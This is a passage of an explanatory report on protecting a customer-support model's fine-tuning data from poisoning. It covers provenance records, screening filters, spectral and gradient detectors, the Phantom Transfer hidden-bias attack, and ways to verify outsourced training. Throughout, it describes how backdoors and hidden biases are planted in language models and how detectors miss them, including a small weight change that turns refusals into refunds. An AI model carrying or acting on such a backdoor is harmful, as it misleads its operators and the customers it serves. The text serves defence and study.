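A deliberate attacker could do better than chance, because at most 400 of the dialogues contribute a value to the fingerprint, and deleting any of the others doesn't change it. Fifty bad dialogues were enough for a backdoor in some of the experiments with Llama, so Datasig can't replace the Merkle root. The tool also counts only exact copies as shared, so two versions of a dataset that differ in the formatting of every record look entirely unrelated. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting*, the page for the software package, calls it a proof of concept.

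### Keeping the history through cleaning and labelling

The 50,000 dialogues did not start out as 50,000 dialogues. Suppose the shop exported 58,000 chats, removed customers' addresses and the empty chats, deleted duplicates, and sent the rest to the contractor for labelling. Each step changes the root on purpose, so the shop cannot check the final set against the original export with a single comparison. It can instead record, for every step, the roots of the input and output, the version of the code, and the person who ran it:

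| Step | Dialogues in → out | Input root | Output root | Code version | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 58,000 → 55,000 | a41c… | 7be0… | clean 2.3 | Shop engineer |
| Deduplication | 55,000 → 50,000 | 7be0… | c92d… | dedup 1.1 | Shop engineer |
| Labelling | 50,000 → 50,000 | c92d… | 1f58… | form 4 | Contractor |

Each step's output root must equal the next step's input root. If someone edits the data between cleaning and deduplication, the roots will not match at that point. Each operator signs their own row, following the agencies' advice that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision.

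An auditor can also rerun the steps that software performs. If the deduplication program always keeps the same copy of a repeated dialogue, anyone with the input and version 1.1 of the code can run it again and should get exactly c92d…. This makes data preparation easier to verify than training, where two runs produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either run. Rerunning doesn't help with labelling, because people's judgements vary, and it may not help with cleaning if a language model rewrites the text. For those steps, the shop relies on the operator's signature and on knowing who labelled each dialogue.

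Stokes and colleagues proposed something similar, called transformation manifests. An object's manifest points to the manifests of the objects it was made from, so a reader can trace a model to its dataset and the dataset to its sources. *Atlas* (2025) collects such information inside the machine-learning system as each transformation happens, because records made afterwards tend to be less accurate.

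C2PA's guidance, which cites Stokes and colleagues, is the closest thing to a current standard for dataset records. Photos and videos can carry a Content Credential inside the file, but text datasets usually can't, so their credential goes in a separate file alongside. A dataset made of many files gets one top-level credential that lists the address and hash of each, and the guidance recommends separate lists for the training, test and evaluation data. The credential for a fine-tuned model or an adapter then lists two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Since the guidance works mainly with whole files, the shop would still need its own tree to find a change in one dialogue.

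### Changing an approved dataset

The shop will want to correct mistakes and add new dialogues, and it can track these changes with version control, as programmers do for code. Each saved version, or commit, has an author, a date, a description and a pointer to the previous version. In Git, the most widely used version control system, a commit's identifier is a hash that covers all of this, so nobody can rewrite an old version without changing the identifier of every later one. Tools such as lakeFS apply the idea to large datasets and let a training job refer to one exact version.

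The shop can keep its approved data on a protected branch, a line of versions that nobody may change directly. If an engineer wants to correct the spelling in forty dialogues, the system creates a new version, with a new root, only after a second person has reviewed the proposed change. The software can compare record hashes to show the reviewer exactly which dialogues differ. The reviewer can read all forty in less than an hour, and can also see whether the proposal changes a dialogue that its description doesn't mention.

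A large delivery is harder to review because nobody will read 1,000 new replies as carefully as 40 corrections. A reviewer who only glances at the replies before approving them adds little protection.

Deletion requests are awkward for a system designed to preserve history. If the shop erases a chat at a customer's request, the approved root no longer matches the remaining data, and the shop has to approve and sign a new version. It also has to remove the chat from older versions and backups, which version control systems keep by design. The agencies prefer append-only storage for training data but accept that owners may need to delete old material.

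The shop can erase a record's text and still use the old root to confirm that the other 49,999 records are unchanged. It keeps the deleted record's hash and combines it with the hashes of the others to recompute the root. But a bare hash of a short message may reveal the message, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and destroy that value when it erases the text.

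### When the poison was there at approval

None of these checks examines whether a dialogue is good, so bad replies that were in the set when the shop signed it will always pass. C2PA (2025) acknowledges the same limit, saying its credentials do not provide "value judgments" about whether the provenance data is true. Stokes and colleagues claim more in their title than their method can deliver. They aim to stop insiders who alter a dataset and intruders who change it in transit, but a hash works against either only if it was computed before the change.

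The records still become valuable once someone discovers the problem by other means, perhaps because a customer reports a strange refund.

If the contractor signed a root for each delivery, the shop can check whether a bad reply was already in the delivery or appeared afterwards. A reply that was in the delivery points to the contractor, while one that appeared later points to someone with access to the shop's systems. Without a signed delivery, each side could blame the other. If the contractor is responsible, the shop can use the source field in each record to find everything else they wrote.

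More detailed logs can help investigators decide what to read first. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system that records when each example was used and for which version of the model, and protects the logs with Merkle roots. It also estimates how much a training example s contributed to the model's answer on a case t, using copies of the model saved during training:

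influence of s on t = Σ (gradient for t) · (gradient for s), summed over the saved copies

A gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on an example. If the gradients for two examples point the same way, learning from one reduces the error on the other, and the score is positive. The shop could take the strange refund as t and start by reading the dialogues with the highest scores. With five saved copies, this would take about 250,000 gradients, one for each dialogue and copy. Chen and colleagues tested their system on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, and on a model for medical data, so its usefulness for language models is unproven. The system's logs also record people by plain hashes of their user IDs, so anyone with a list of the IDs could identify them.

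The shop can then go back to the last version of the dataset from before the contractor's first delivery, if it kept a copy, since nobody can rebuild data from a hash. Models already trained on the bad version will still need retraining. If the shop recorded the dataset's root with every model it trained, it can look up which ones are affected, which might include the live assistant, a pilot version for the sales team and an adapter it gave to a partner. Without those records, the shop would have to treat every model it had trained since hiring the contractor as suspect.

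## Can inspection find bad examples that were there from the start?

Inspection can find crude poison, such as openly harmful answers or an odd phrase repeated in hundreds of examples, but it is much worse at finding bad examples that look like good ones. The shop can read some of its dialogues itself and run programs that give every dialogue a suspicion score.

### Reading a sample

Suppose 250 of the 50,000 dialogues are bad, and someone at the shop reads 200 chosen at random. Each of the 200 has a 99.5% chance of being good, so the chance that the sample contains no bad dialogue at all is

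0.995^200 ≈ 37%

On average the sample contains one bad dialogue, and finding it helps only if the reader recognises it. A reply that approves a refund without any checks can look like good service. If a reader recognises a bad dialogue with probability r, the chance of noticing nothing in n dialogues is (1 − 0.005r)^n:

| Chance of recognising a bad dialogue | Chance of noticing nothing in 200 | Dialogues to read for a 95% chance of noticing one |
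|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 598 |
| 50% | 61% | 1,197 |
| 10% | 90% | 5,990 |

Reading 5,990 dialogues at a minute each would take about 100 hours. The shop can avoid most of that work if it recorded who wrote each reply. If all 250 bad dialogues are among the contractor's 1,000, a quarter of that batch is bad. Even a reader who recognises only one bad dialogue in ten would then have a 95% chance of spotting at least one after reading 119 of the contractor's dialogues. So it makes sense to sample each contributor separately, although this helps less if the bad dialogues come from many people.

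### Unusual words and suspicious meanings

The simplest programs compare the words in a suspect dataset with those in a trusted one. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, included this method in a test of eleven defences. They gave each word w a score:

score of w = (share of w in the suspect set) / (share of w in the reference set + 1/N)

N is the size of the reference set, and the 1/N prevents division by zero. Suppose both sets contain 5 million words. A nonsense word that appears once in each of 250 bad dialogues, and never in the reference set, scores 250. A common word equally frequent in both sets scores about 1. The program removes every example that contains a word scoring above a cut-off, which the team chose so that the filter would remove at most 5% of an ordinary dataset.

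This works well against a made-up trigger word. On an older backdoor dataset whose trigger was "BadMagick", the filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. The filter has little to detect if the attacker uses ordinary words.

Other programs look for text that is hard to predict, on the theory that an inserted trigger makes a sentence read oddly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a 2026 paper, shows how this can fail on poison hidden in training data that people offer as a way to raise a model's benchmark scores. The poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones, so a filter set to flag up to 5% of clean examples caught only 2.8% of the poison in data for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

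The researchers also ranked examples by the model's error on them after some training on the poisoned data. On two of three datasets, every poisoned example had a lower error than every clean one. Flagging unusually low errors would have separated them perfectly, but the usual filter flags high ones, and nobody knows in advance whether an attack's examples will have unusually low or high errors.

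A language-model judge can check an example's meaning as well as its wording. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge first reads up to 1,000 examples and lists any suspicious themes, then goes through the dataset and removes examples that match them. They also tested a stronger version that skips the first step and gives the judge a full description of the attack.

The judge found every "BadMagick" example. The informed version also found all the poison in a dataset about Israeli dishes, taken from earlier research on training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The word filter found none of that poison. But the uninformed judge removed 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, the shop would lose about 3,900 good dialogues.

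Judges and statistical detectors do worse when the poison resembles the rest of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model leak proprietary data, into 5,040 ordinary maths problems with solutions. Most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a judge found none of the poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the poison a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

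Existing software for finding faults in program code may not detect poisoned examples. In *Train in Vain* (2026), a standard code scanner with 33 rules raised alerts on 4.3% of the clean samples and 4.3% of the poisoned ones. The researchers then trained a detector on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, but any setting that caught more poisoned samples also flagged large amounts of clean code. They conclude only that this detector failed, and don't rule out a better one.

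### Patterns inside the model

A bad example that looks normal as text may still stand out in a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes the example. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed grouping training examples by their activations. The model may give the same answer to clean and poisoned examples for different reasons, and the poisoned examples can then form a separate group.

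Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned a similar idea into a score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure for models of program code. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations hᵢ for each example. For all examples with the same label, the defender computes the average h̄ and subtracts it from each hᵢ. Stacked as rows, these differences form a matrix. Its top singular vector, v, is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example's score is the square of its projection onto that direction:

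score of example i = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

A case with only two activations per example shows why this can work. Suppose four clean examples lie at (0, 1), four more at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), so the differences from it are (−2, 1) or (−2, −1) for the clean examples and (8, 0) for the poisoned ones. These differences vary most in the first number, so v = (1, 0). Each clean example scores 4 and each poisoned one scores 64.

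If the clean examples were instead at (0, 10) and (0, −10), the examples would vary most along the second number, so v would become (0, 1). The clean examples would then score 100 and the poisoned ones 0. Something similar could happen in the shop's data if questions about ovens differ from complaints about deliveries more than bad replies differ from good ones. The dialogues also have no labels, so the shop would have to decide which ones to compare with each other.

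On images, the method worked well at first. In one test, Tran and colleagues mixed 500 poisoned images with wrong labels into 5,000 correctly labelled ones. Distance from the average did not separate the two groups well, which is why the direction v matters. After the team removed the high-scoring images and retrained the model, its error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

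A subtler attack defeated the method within a year. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers used the method to search sets of 800 images, each containing 100 poisoned ones, and let it flag 135 per set. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the image pairs they tested, and almost half in the best case. They had made the search easier by restricting it to the poisoned category, which a real defender would not know.

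### Gradients and false alarms

Newer methods use each example's gradient instead of its activations. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of each example for the model's last layer, the one that turns activations into words. The result is a matrix, which they break down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. They keep the 16 strongest and divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

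score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

A gradient with 97% of its strength in one direction and 1% in each of three others scores 0.06, while one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they train the model on both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's response. The program plots the scores for the whole dataset and puts the cut-off in the valley between the low scores and the high ones. If there is no clear valley, it sets the cut-off at 0.7.

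They tested the method with Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with a tenth of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare character strings, a fixed sentence, several words placed in different parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and models trained on the remaining data never showed the backdoor. It also found all the poison when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues compared it with two clustering methods, CUBE and GraCeFul, which performed much worse when more than half of the data was poisoned, because poisoned examples were no longer the exception.

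False alarms varied much more. On a dataset called WebQA, over two-fifths of the examples that GradSentry flagged were clean. The team also ran it on versions of the datasets without any poison, where every flag is a mistake. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of examples on average, compared with 21% for GraCeFul and 27% for CUBE. The next table applies its false-alarm rates to the shop's 49,750 good dialogues and assumes that it finds all 250 bad ones:

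| Dataset that supplies the rate | Clean examples flagged | Good dialogues flagged at the shop | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA or CoQA | 0.06% | 30 | 89% |
| NQ | 0.58% | 289 | 46% |
| WebQA | 10.64% | 5,293 | 4.5% |

Even at the WebQA rate, the shop would have to read about 5,500 dialogues instead of 50,000. At the reported speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, computing the scores would take less than an hour on similar hardware. The shop could also delete all the flagged dialogues unread, but it might lose its rarest and most useful ones.

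However, these detection rates may not carry over to the shop. All four attacks taught the model to end its responses with the same invitation to click a link. Zhao and colleagues say this ending dominates the gradient, but a bad refund approval would not have one like it.

Answer length may also have helped the method. The gradient is a sum with one term for each word piece in the answer, and each term adds at most one direction, so an answer of two word pieces can't score above 0.25. Correct answers in question-answering datasets are often only a few words long, and the added link made them much longer. Good support replies are also long, so their scores might overlap with those of bad ones.

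The team tested an attacker who knows the method and pads the poisoned examples with normal text, and GradSentry still found every poisoned example. They did not test an attacker who writes poisoned examples to get low scores, so they limit their claim of robustness.

### Poison that survived screening

The strongest evidence against relying on inspection comes from *Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues first released in February 2026 and have since revised. The attack gives a model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject. They used Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. Their training data came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and the answers looked like ordinary short replies. One described an API, the interface through which programs communicate, as "a software intermediary".

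They fine-tuned four main models on this data: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and OLMo-2-13B from the research institute Ai2. Afterwards they asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the attacker's choice. Each figure below is the average of 16 training runs, one for each pairing of a model and a subject:

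| Treatment of the poisoned data | How often the model named the attacker's choice |
|---|---|
| No defence | 51% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 56% |
| Word comparison with ordinary data | 52% |
| Word comparison with a clean version of the same data | 53% |
| Judge that doesn't know the attack | 53% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 48% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 36% |
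| Models trained on clean data instead | 0.25% |

Random removal was a control, and the apparent five-point increase from it is probably due to chance. Most of the other differences are no larger. Only rewriting made a clear difference, and even then the attack worked more than a third of the time.

The filters failed because they flagged very few of the poisoned examples. The informed judge caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of them, depending on the subject, and the uninformed one at most 1.2%. The word filters caught 4% to 5%, about the same share as they would flag by mistake in a clean dataset.

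The team tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. The model still named the attacker's choice 30% to 64% of the time after activation clustering and 36% to 78% of the time after spectral signatures. The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison for all four subjects, an advantage no actual defender would have. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three.

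These word filters and judges do work against some attacks. They found "BadMagick" and other older attacks. The informed judge also removed every example of two attacks that hide information in innocent-looking answers, and it flagged no clean examples.

Most of the tests also used datasets in which every example was poisoned. This puts clustering and spectral signatures at a disadvantage, because they are designed to detect a minority of examples that differ from the rest. Draganov and colleagues also took the activations from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods used a model trained on the suspect data. The results are therefore weaker evidence about these two methods than about word filters and judges. The eleven defences tested did not include GradSentry.

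The attack's strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, so the shop's 250 bad dialogues would be a much weaker version. The shop might get a fully poisoned dataset if it bought all its dialogues from one supplier, who had generated them with a tampered model. But the filters can fail even when some of the data is clean. In another test, half of 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the fondness appeared only when a question touched on a certain subject. That version also still worked despite the informed judge and the rewriting.

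Nobody has properly tested whether people could spot these poisoned examples. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not run a study with human reviewers. They used the attack to make a model claim to be conscious or superintelligent, but did not test whether it could cause harmful actions such as improper refunds.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which training data that had passed a safety screen still made a small model misaligned.

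### Questioning the finished model

Even when the examples look harmless, questioning the model trained on them may reveal the attack. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden bias toward Reagan four direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of all four poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a single positive result is weak evidence. It mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of the evaluations of any model, so an auditor might learn that a model has a problem without learning what it is.

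Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, did worse. On its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 with the standard instructions, and the clean model scored 6.4.

Direct questions also worked poorly when the fondness needed a trigger. They raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo-2. The rate for the clean model was 10%. The judge never identified the problem as a backdoor.

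*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a more targeted audit for attacks that affect only one kind of task, like the poem-writing attack in PoisonForge. The audit shortlists three tasks that may be poisoned, then tests each one. With a threshold strict enough to clear all 30 clean models in one group, it identified the right task for 27 poisoned models. Looser thresholds raised this to as many as 72 but flagged more clean models. An organisation that uses such an audit has to decide how many clean models it is willing to investigate or reject for each poisoned one it catches.

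### What the shop can expect from inspection

Inspection is worth doing because it takes little effort and many attacks are crude. It can also catch honest mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide. The shop could run a word comparison and a judge over the full set, then have someone read the flagged dialogues and a random sample from each contributor.

Inspection should also compare groups of dialogues, since some problems can't be seen in any single dialogue. In the earlier product recall case, each promise of a refund was correct when the contractor's team wrote it. Counting refunds by product would show the problem if, say, nine in ten dishwasher dialogues ended in a refund and only one in ten oven dialogues did.

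Draganov and colleagues want developers to combine such checks of the whole dataset with provenance records and audits of the trained model, because even a judge with a full description of the attack could not recognise most of the bad examples. Neither provenance records nor audits depend on recognising them. If the shop knows who wrote each reply, and with which model, it can refuse sources it has no reason to trust and limit how much any one source contributes. An audit examines what the model does after training.

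A trusted contractor can still send bad data, and the questions that exposed the simple version of the attack mostly missed the version with a trigger. Draganov and colleagues therefore also recommend examining the model's internals, for example by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have developed similar tests for adapter weights.

The shop has an advantage over a general auditor because it knows which mistakes would cost it money. It can ask the finished assistant for an undeserved refund on every product it sells, in the words of real customers, and compare the answers with its refund policy.

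## Can anyone check that a model was trained on the approved data?

People can check this to some extent, but usually only if whoever trains the model cooperates from the start. If the shop does its own fine-tuning, its engineers can record which dataset went into which model. If it pays a cloud company, it sends off a dataset and gets back a file of numbers, or only access to a model over the internet. The shop can sign its 50,000 dialogues and the company can sign the model it returns, but the two signatures don't show that the model came from the dialogues.

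A dishonest provider could save money by returning the base model unchanged or by training on only part of the data. An employee of the provider could also add 250 dialogues of their own. Ordinary tests might miss this. In one experiment in *OVIG*, which proposes a way to audit outsourced training, an attacker interfered with the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B and changed all ten predictions it targeted, while the model's overall accuracy moved by 0.024 percentage points.

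### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to repeat the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log of the run. It holds copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints), the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the next checkpoint W. The interval passes if

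distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ can't be zero, because rounding makes even honest runs differ slightly. It must also be much smaller than the distance between two models trained independently on the same data, or the check would accept unrelated models.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which appeared five months after the original proposal, showed how an attacker could exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), written by a group that included several of the scheme's designers, described further weaknesses. The original checker also selected the intervals in which the weights had changed most, so a cheat could try to tamper only where the changes were small.

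Checkpoints take up a lot of space, so trainers prefer to save few of them. But rounding differences grow over longer intervals, and δ has to grow with them. The *OVIG* team tested what this allows. Their attacker pushed each update towards a wrong answer as hard as the check would tolerate, and picked cases in which the model was already close to that answer. These are the attack's success rates against a check on the distance between weights:

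| Steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B (language model) | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

*OVIG* compares gradients instead. The checker repeats an interval of training, then uses the same batch to compute the gradient at its own endpoint and at the provider's. The checker examines the whole range of differences because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. The limit is three times the level of difference measured in honest runs on various GPUs. The attack never succeeded against this check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

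Repeating the whole training run would double the computation, so *OVIG* checks a random sample. The provider must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which intervals the checkers will repeat. For a million-step run that trained one part of Qwen3-4B, *OVIG* estimates that saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. It also estimates that an audit with five checkers and a 5% sample would add 14.3% to the computation. *SciCheck* (2026), a related system for scientific research, saves space by keeping only the segments that it later draws for checking.

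A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of catching a provider who tampers with a single interval. *OVIG* therefore makes the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if any interval fails. If p is the chance of detection and f the chance that an honest provider fails the audit, cheating doesn't pay when

deposit > (training cost saved + (1 − p) × gain from cheating) / (p − f) − fee

The team uses f = 0.5%. If someone at the provider could make $100,000 from improper refunds by tampering with one interval, the deposit would have to be about $2.1 million, even ignoring any savings on training costs. Deposits can discourage a provider from skimping on training, but they are a poor defence against someone with a lot to gain from a backdoor.

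Honest providers can also fail the check. It wrongly rejected 1.1% of intervals on general instructions when it used limits from a mathematics dataset. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time, so the limits need to be set separately for different kinds of data.

A log that passes the check isn't full proof of which data the provider used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes "forgeability", a trainer's ability to replace some logged examples with others that produce almost the same updates. This matters more in disputes over whether the provider used someone's private data than for backdoors, because the logged examples must still lead to nearly the same weights, although small deviations can add up over many intervals.

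The shop's own run would take only 1,000 steps for one pass through 50,000 dialogues at 50 per batch, so the shop could repeat the whole run if it had the hardware and the provider shared the checkpoints. Any outside checkers it hired would see its customers' chats, because *OVIG* offers no privacy during an audit.

### Secret markers

A customer cannot repeat the training if the provider keeps the model's weights secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called vTune that works without access to the weights and takes much less computation than repeating the training. The customer plants a harmless backdoor in its own data and later checks whether the model learned it.

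The customer copies a few examples, adds a secret trigger phrase to the end of each question, and puts a secret signature phrase at the start of each answer. A language model writes both phrases to fit the subject. In most of the experiments, the marked copies amounted to about 0.5% of the original data, which would be 250 dialogues for the shop. After training, the customer asks the model questions that end with the trigger and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

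The statistical test asks how likely this result would be if the provider hadn't trained on the markers and had only guessed the signature. If q is the chance that the best guess is right, the chance of at least m matches among N markers is

p-value = Σ C(N, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(N − j), summed from j = m to N

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j markers from N. For a set of 10,000 recipes with 50 markers, five of which had to match, Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

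That figure exaggerates the evidence because the formula treats every match as a separate lucky guess. All the markers share one signature, so a provider who guessed it once would match them all. The reported p-value implies q ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or about six chances in 100 billion. This is still strong evidence that the model trained on some of the markers.

The test worked on most of the models and datasets. Honestly trained models usually produced the signature more than 90% of the time, although Llama 2 7B did so only 36% of the time on Japanese news summaries. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, produced it every time. The markers added about 1% to the training work, and ten questions were enough for the test.

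vTune is less good at showing that the provider used all the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 50 markers among 10,000 examples, a provider would have to train on about 51% of the set to have an even chance of including half the markers. But a model may not need to see half of them. In one of their experiments, five markers were enough for the model to produce the signature every time. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the shop's data would include about 25 of the 250 markers and would probably pass. The shop could use a different trigger and signature for each contributor's dialogues, which would at least show that the provider had used some of each batch.

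The test also depends on the provider not finding the markers. When asked to look for them, GPT-4o found them in only one of 11 datasets, which had ten markers among its 100 examples. A simple search for repeated ten-word phrases did better. In two of the five datasets searched this way, it found part of the signature after going through only 0.5% of the examples.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the provider added no other data. A model trained on all 50,000 dialogues, the markers and 250 bad dialogues from a dishonest employee would pass. The test also can't show how many times the provider went through the data, or whether the provider used LoRA when the customer had paid for full fine-tuning.

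### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof can rule out extra data without revealing the approved data. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, first released in October 2025 and since revised, applies these proofs to LoRA training.

Before training starts, the provider publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, the hash of the starting model, and the hash of a file that fixes the training rules. At each step it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that it calculated the update by those rules, and that only the adapter changed. Each proof also ties the model's hash before the step to its hash after it:

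h₀ → h₁ → h₂ → … → h₁₀₀₀

If the provider secretly added a training step that used its own dialogues, it couldn't produce a valid proof for that step, and leaving the step out would break the chain.

The provider then combines the proofs in pairs and repeats this with the results until one proof remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 proofs. The customer checks that proof against the published hashes and the hash of the finished model.

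Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider has to round the model's calculations. By default, the system multiplies each value by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and rounds the result, so 0.1 becomes 1,638, which stands for 0.09998. The system also approximates functions that are hard to prove exactly. As a result, the model's perplexity was 2% to 3% higher than after ordinary LoRA training, a small loss of quality.

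Most of the cost falls on the provider. With texts of 2,048 tokens and a server with several 80-gigabyte GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Proved one after another, the shop's 1,000 steps would take

1,000 × 16.8 s ≈ 4.7 hours, or 1,000 × 31.2 s ≈ 8.7 hours

Doubling the length of the texts would raise the rank-8 figure to about 11 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 200 milliseconds.

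These timings are hard to apply elsewhere, because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* gives neither the base model's name nor its size. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher figures for named models. For a single training example on one 80-gigabyte GPU, Llama-3.2-3B needed 122 seconds for proving and 156 seconds for preparing the cryptographic commitments. OPT-13B needed 249 and 554 seconds. Checking the proofs took less than four seconds for each model. If proving and preparation time grew in proportion to the number of examples, one pass through the shop's dialogues would take about 160 days for Llama-3.2-3B and 465 days for OPT-13B.

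The two systems differ in design and hardware, but those differences don't obviously explain a gap between hours and months. The shop should ask for a trial on its own model before planning around either estimate. Still, such proofs now cover much larger models than before. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 system needed 15 minutes to prove a training step of 16 examples on a model with only about 10 million parameters.

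Neither a hash nor a proof of training shows whether the approved data was good. The shop should also choose the random seed that sets the order of the data, or use one that neither side controls. In the earlier experiments on leaking credentials, changing only the seed made a large difference to the backdoor, so a provider that could try many seeds might pick a harmful one.

### Is a small change a safe change?

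Another approach ignores the data and limits how far the model may move from a trusted base. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, designed certificates for this purpose. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the base model and W* the same matrix after fine-tuning, the change is

Δ = W* − W₀

The customer can limit the size of Δ (its norm), its rank, or the number of weights that differ. The provider then proves that it kept to the limit without revealing either set of weights.

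The rank certificate turns the matrix into a polynomial. Suppose a customer allows a change of rank 1, and the provider's change has the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). Written as a polynomial, it is

2 + 4y + 3x + 6xy = (2 + 3x)(1 + 2y)

Because the matrix has rank 1, its polynomial splits into one factor in x and one in y. The provider commits to the polynomial and its factors, and the customer picks a random point to check that the polynomial equals the product of the factors. At x = 5 and y = 7, both equal 255. If the last entry of the matrix were 7 instead of 6, the polynomial would equal 290 and the check would fail. A false claim can match at a few points, but with very large numbers a random point is almost never one of them. For a higher rank limit r, the provider supplies r such products and adds them.

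The norm certificate needs more work. Shang and Chen limit the most that Δ can stretch any input, but their random test depends on the sum of all its squared entries, which can give a very different value. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches inputs by a factor of at most 1, but the square root of its summed squares is 64. An honest provider with such an update could therefore fail the test.

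Even a perfect certificate wouldn't show that the model is safe. Consider a change to one matrix,

Δ = 0.1 × uvᵀ, so that h = W₀x + 0.1 × u(v·x)

where u and v are lists of numbers with length 1. This change has rank 1 and a norm of only 0.1. Suppose v·x is 0 for ordinary messages and 30 when a message contains the attacker's phrase. Ordinary messages then produce exactly the same output as before, while the phrase moves the output by 3 in the direction u, which might be enough to turn a refusal into a refund. Real models are messier, but neither limit rules out this kind of change.

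Shang and Chen suggest that backdoors usually need larger or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning does. The experiments with LoRA are evidence against this, since poisoned data can plant a backdoor in an adapter whose rank is limited by design. Shang and Chen also accept that a model could behave harmfully within the permitted limits.

Their certificates would still help against a provider that swaps in a different base model or changes layers it had promised to leave alone. The shop needs a certificate only if the provider keeps the weights secret, because a shop with both the base and fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other and measure the difference itself.

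### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and sign a statement of which program they loaded. In principle, a program in such an area could check the dataset's root, train the model, and sign the finished model's hash. The shop would then have a signed link between the dataset and the model, and the provider's staff couldn't read the dialogues.

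This link is only as reliable as the hardware and the program. The shop must trust the chip's maker and the isolation between the protected area and the rest of the machine. *OVIG* notes that researchers have recently found ways to attack AI workloads even on such hardware.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that using an enclave added 3% to 6% to the running time. The enclave protected only the software that prepared the training run and chose the batches, not the training itself, so protecting the full run could slow it down more.

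The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Rules out extra data? | Added cost | Who else sees the data? | What must the customer trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
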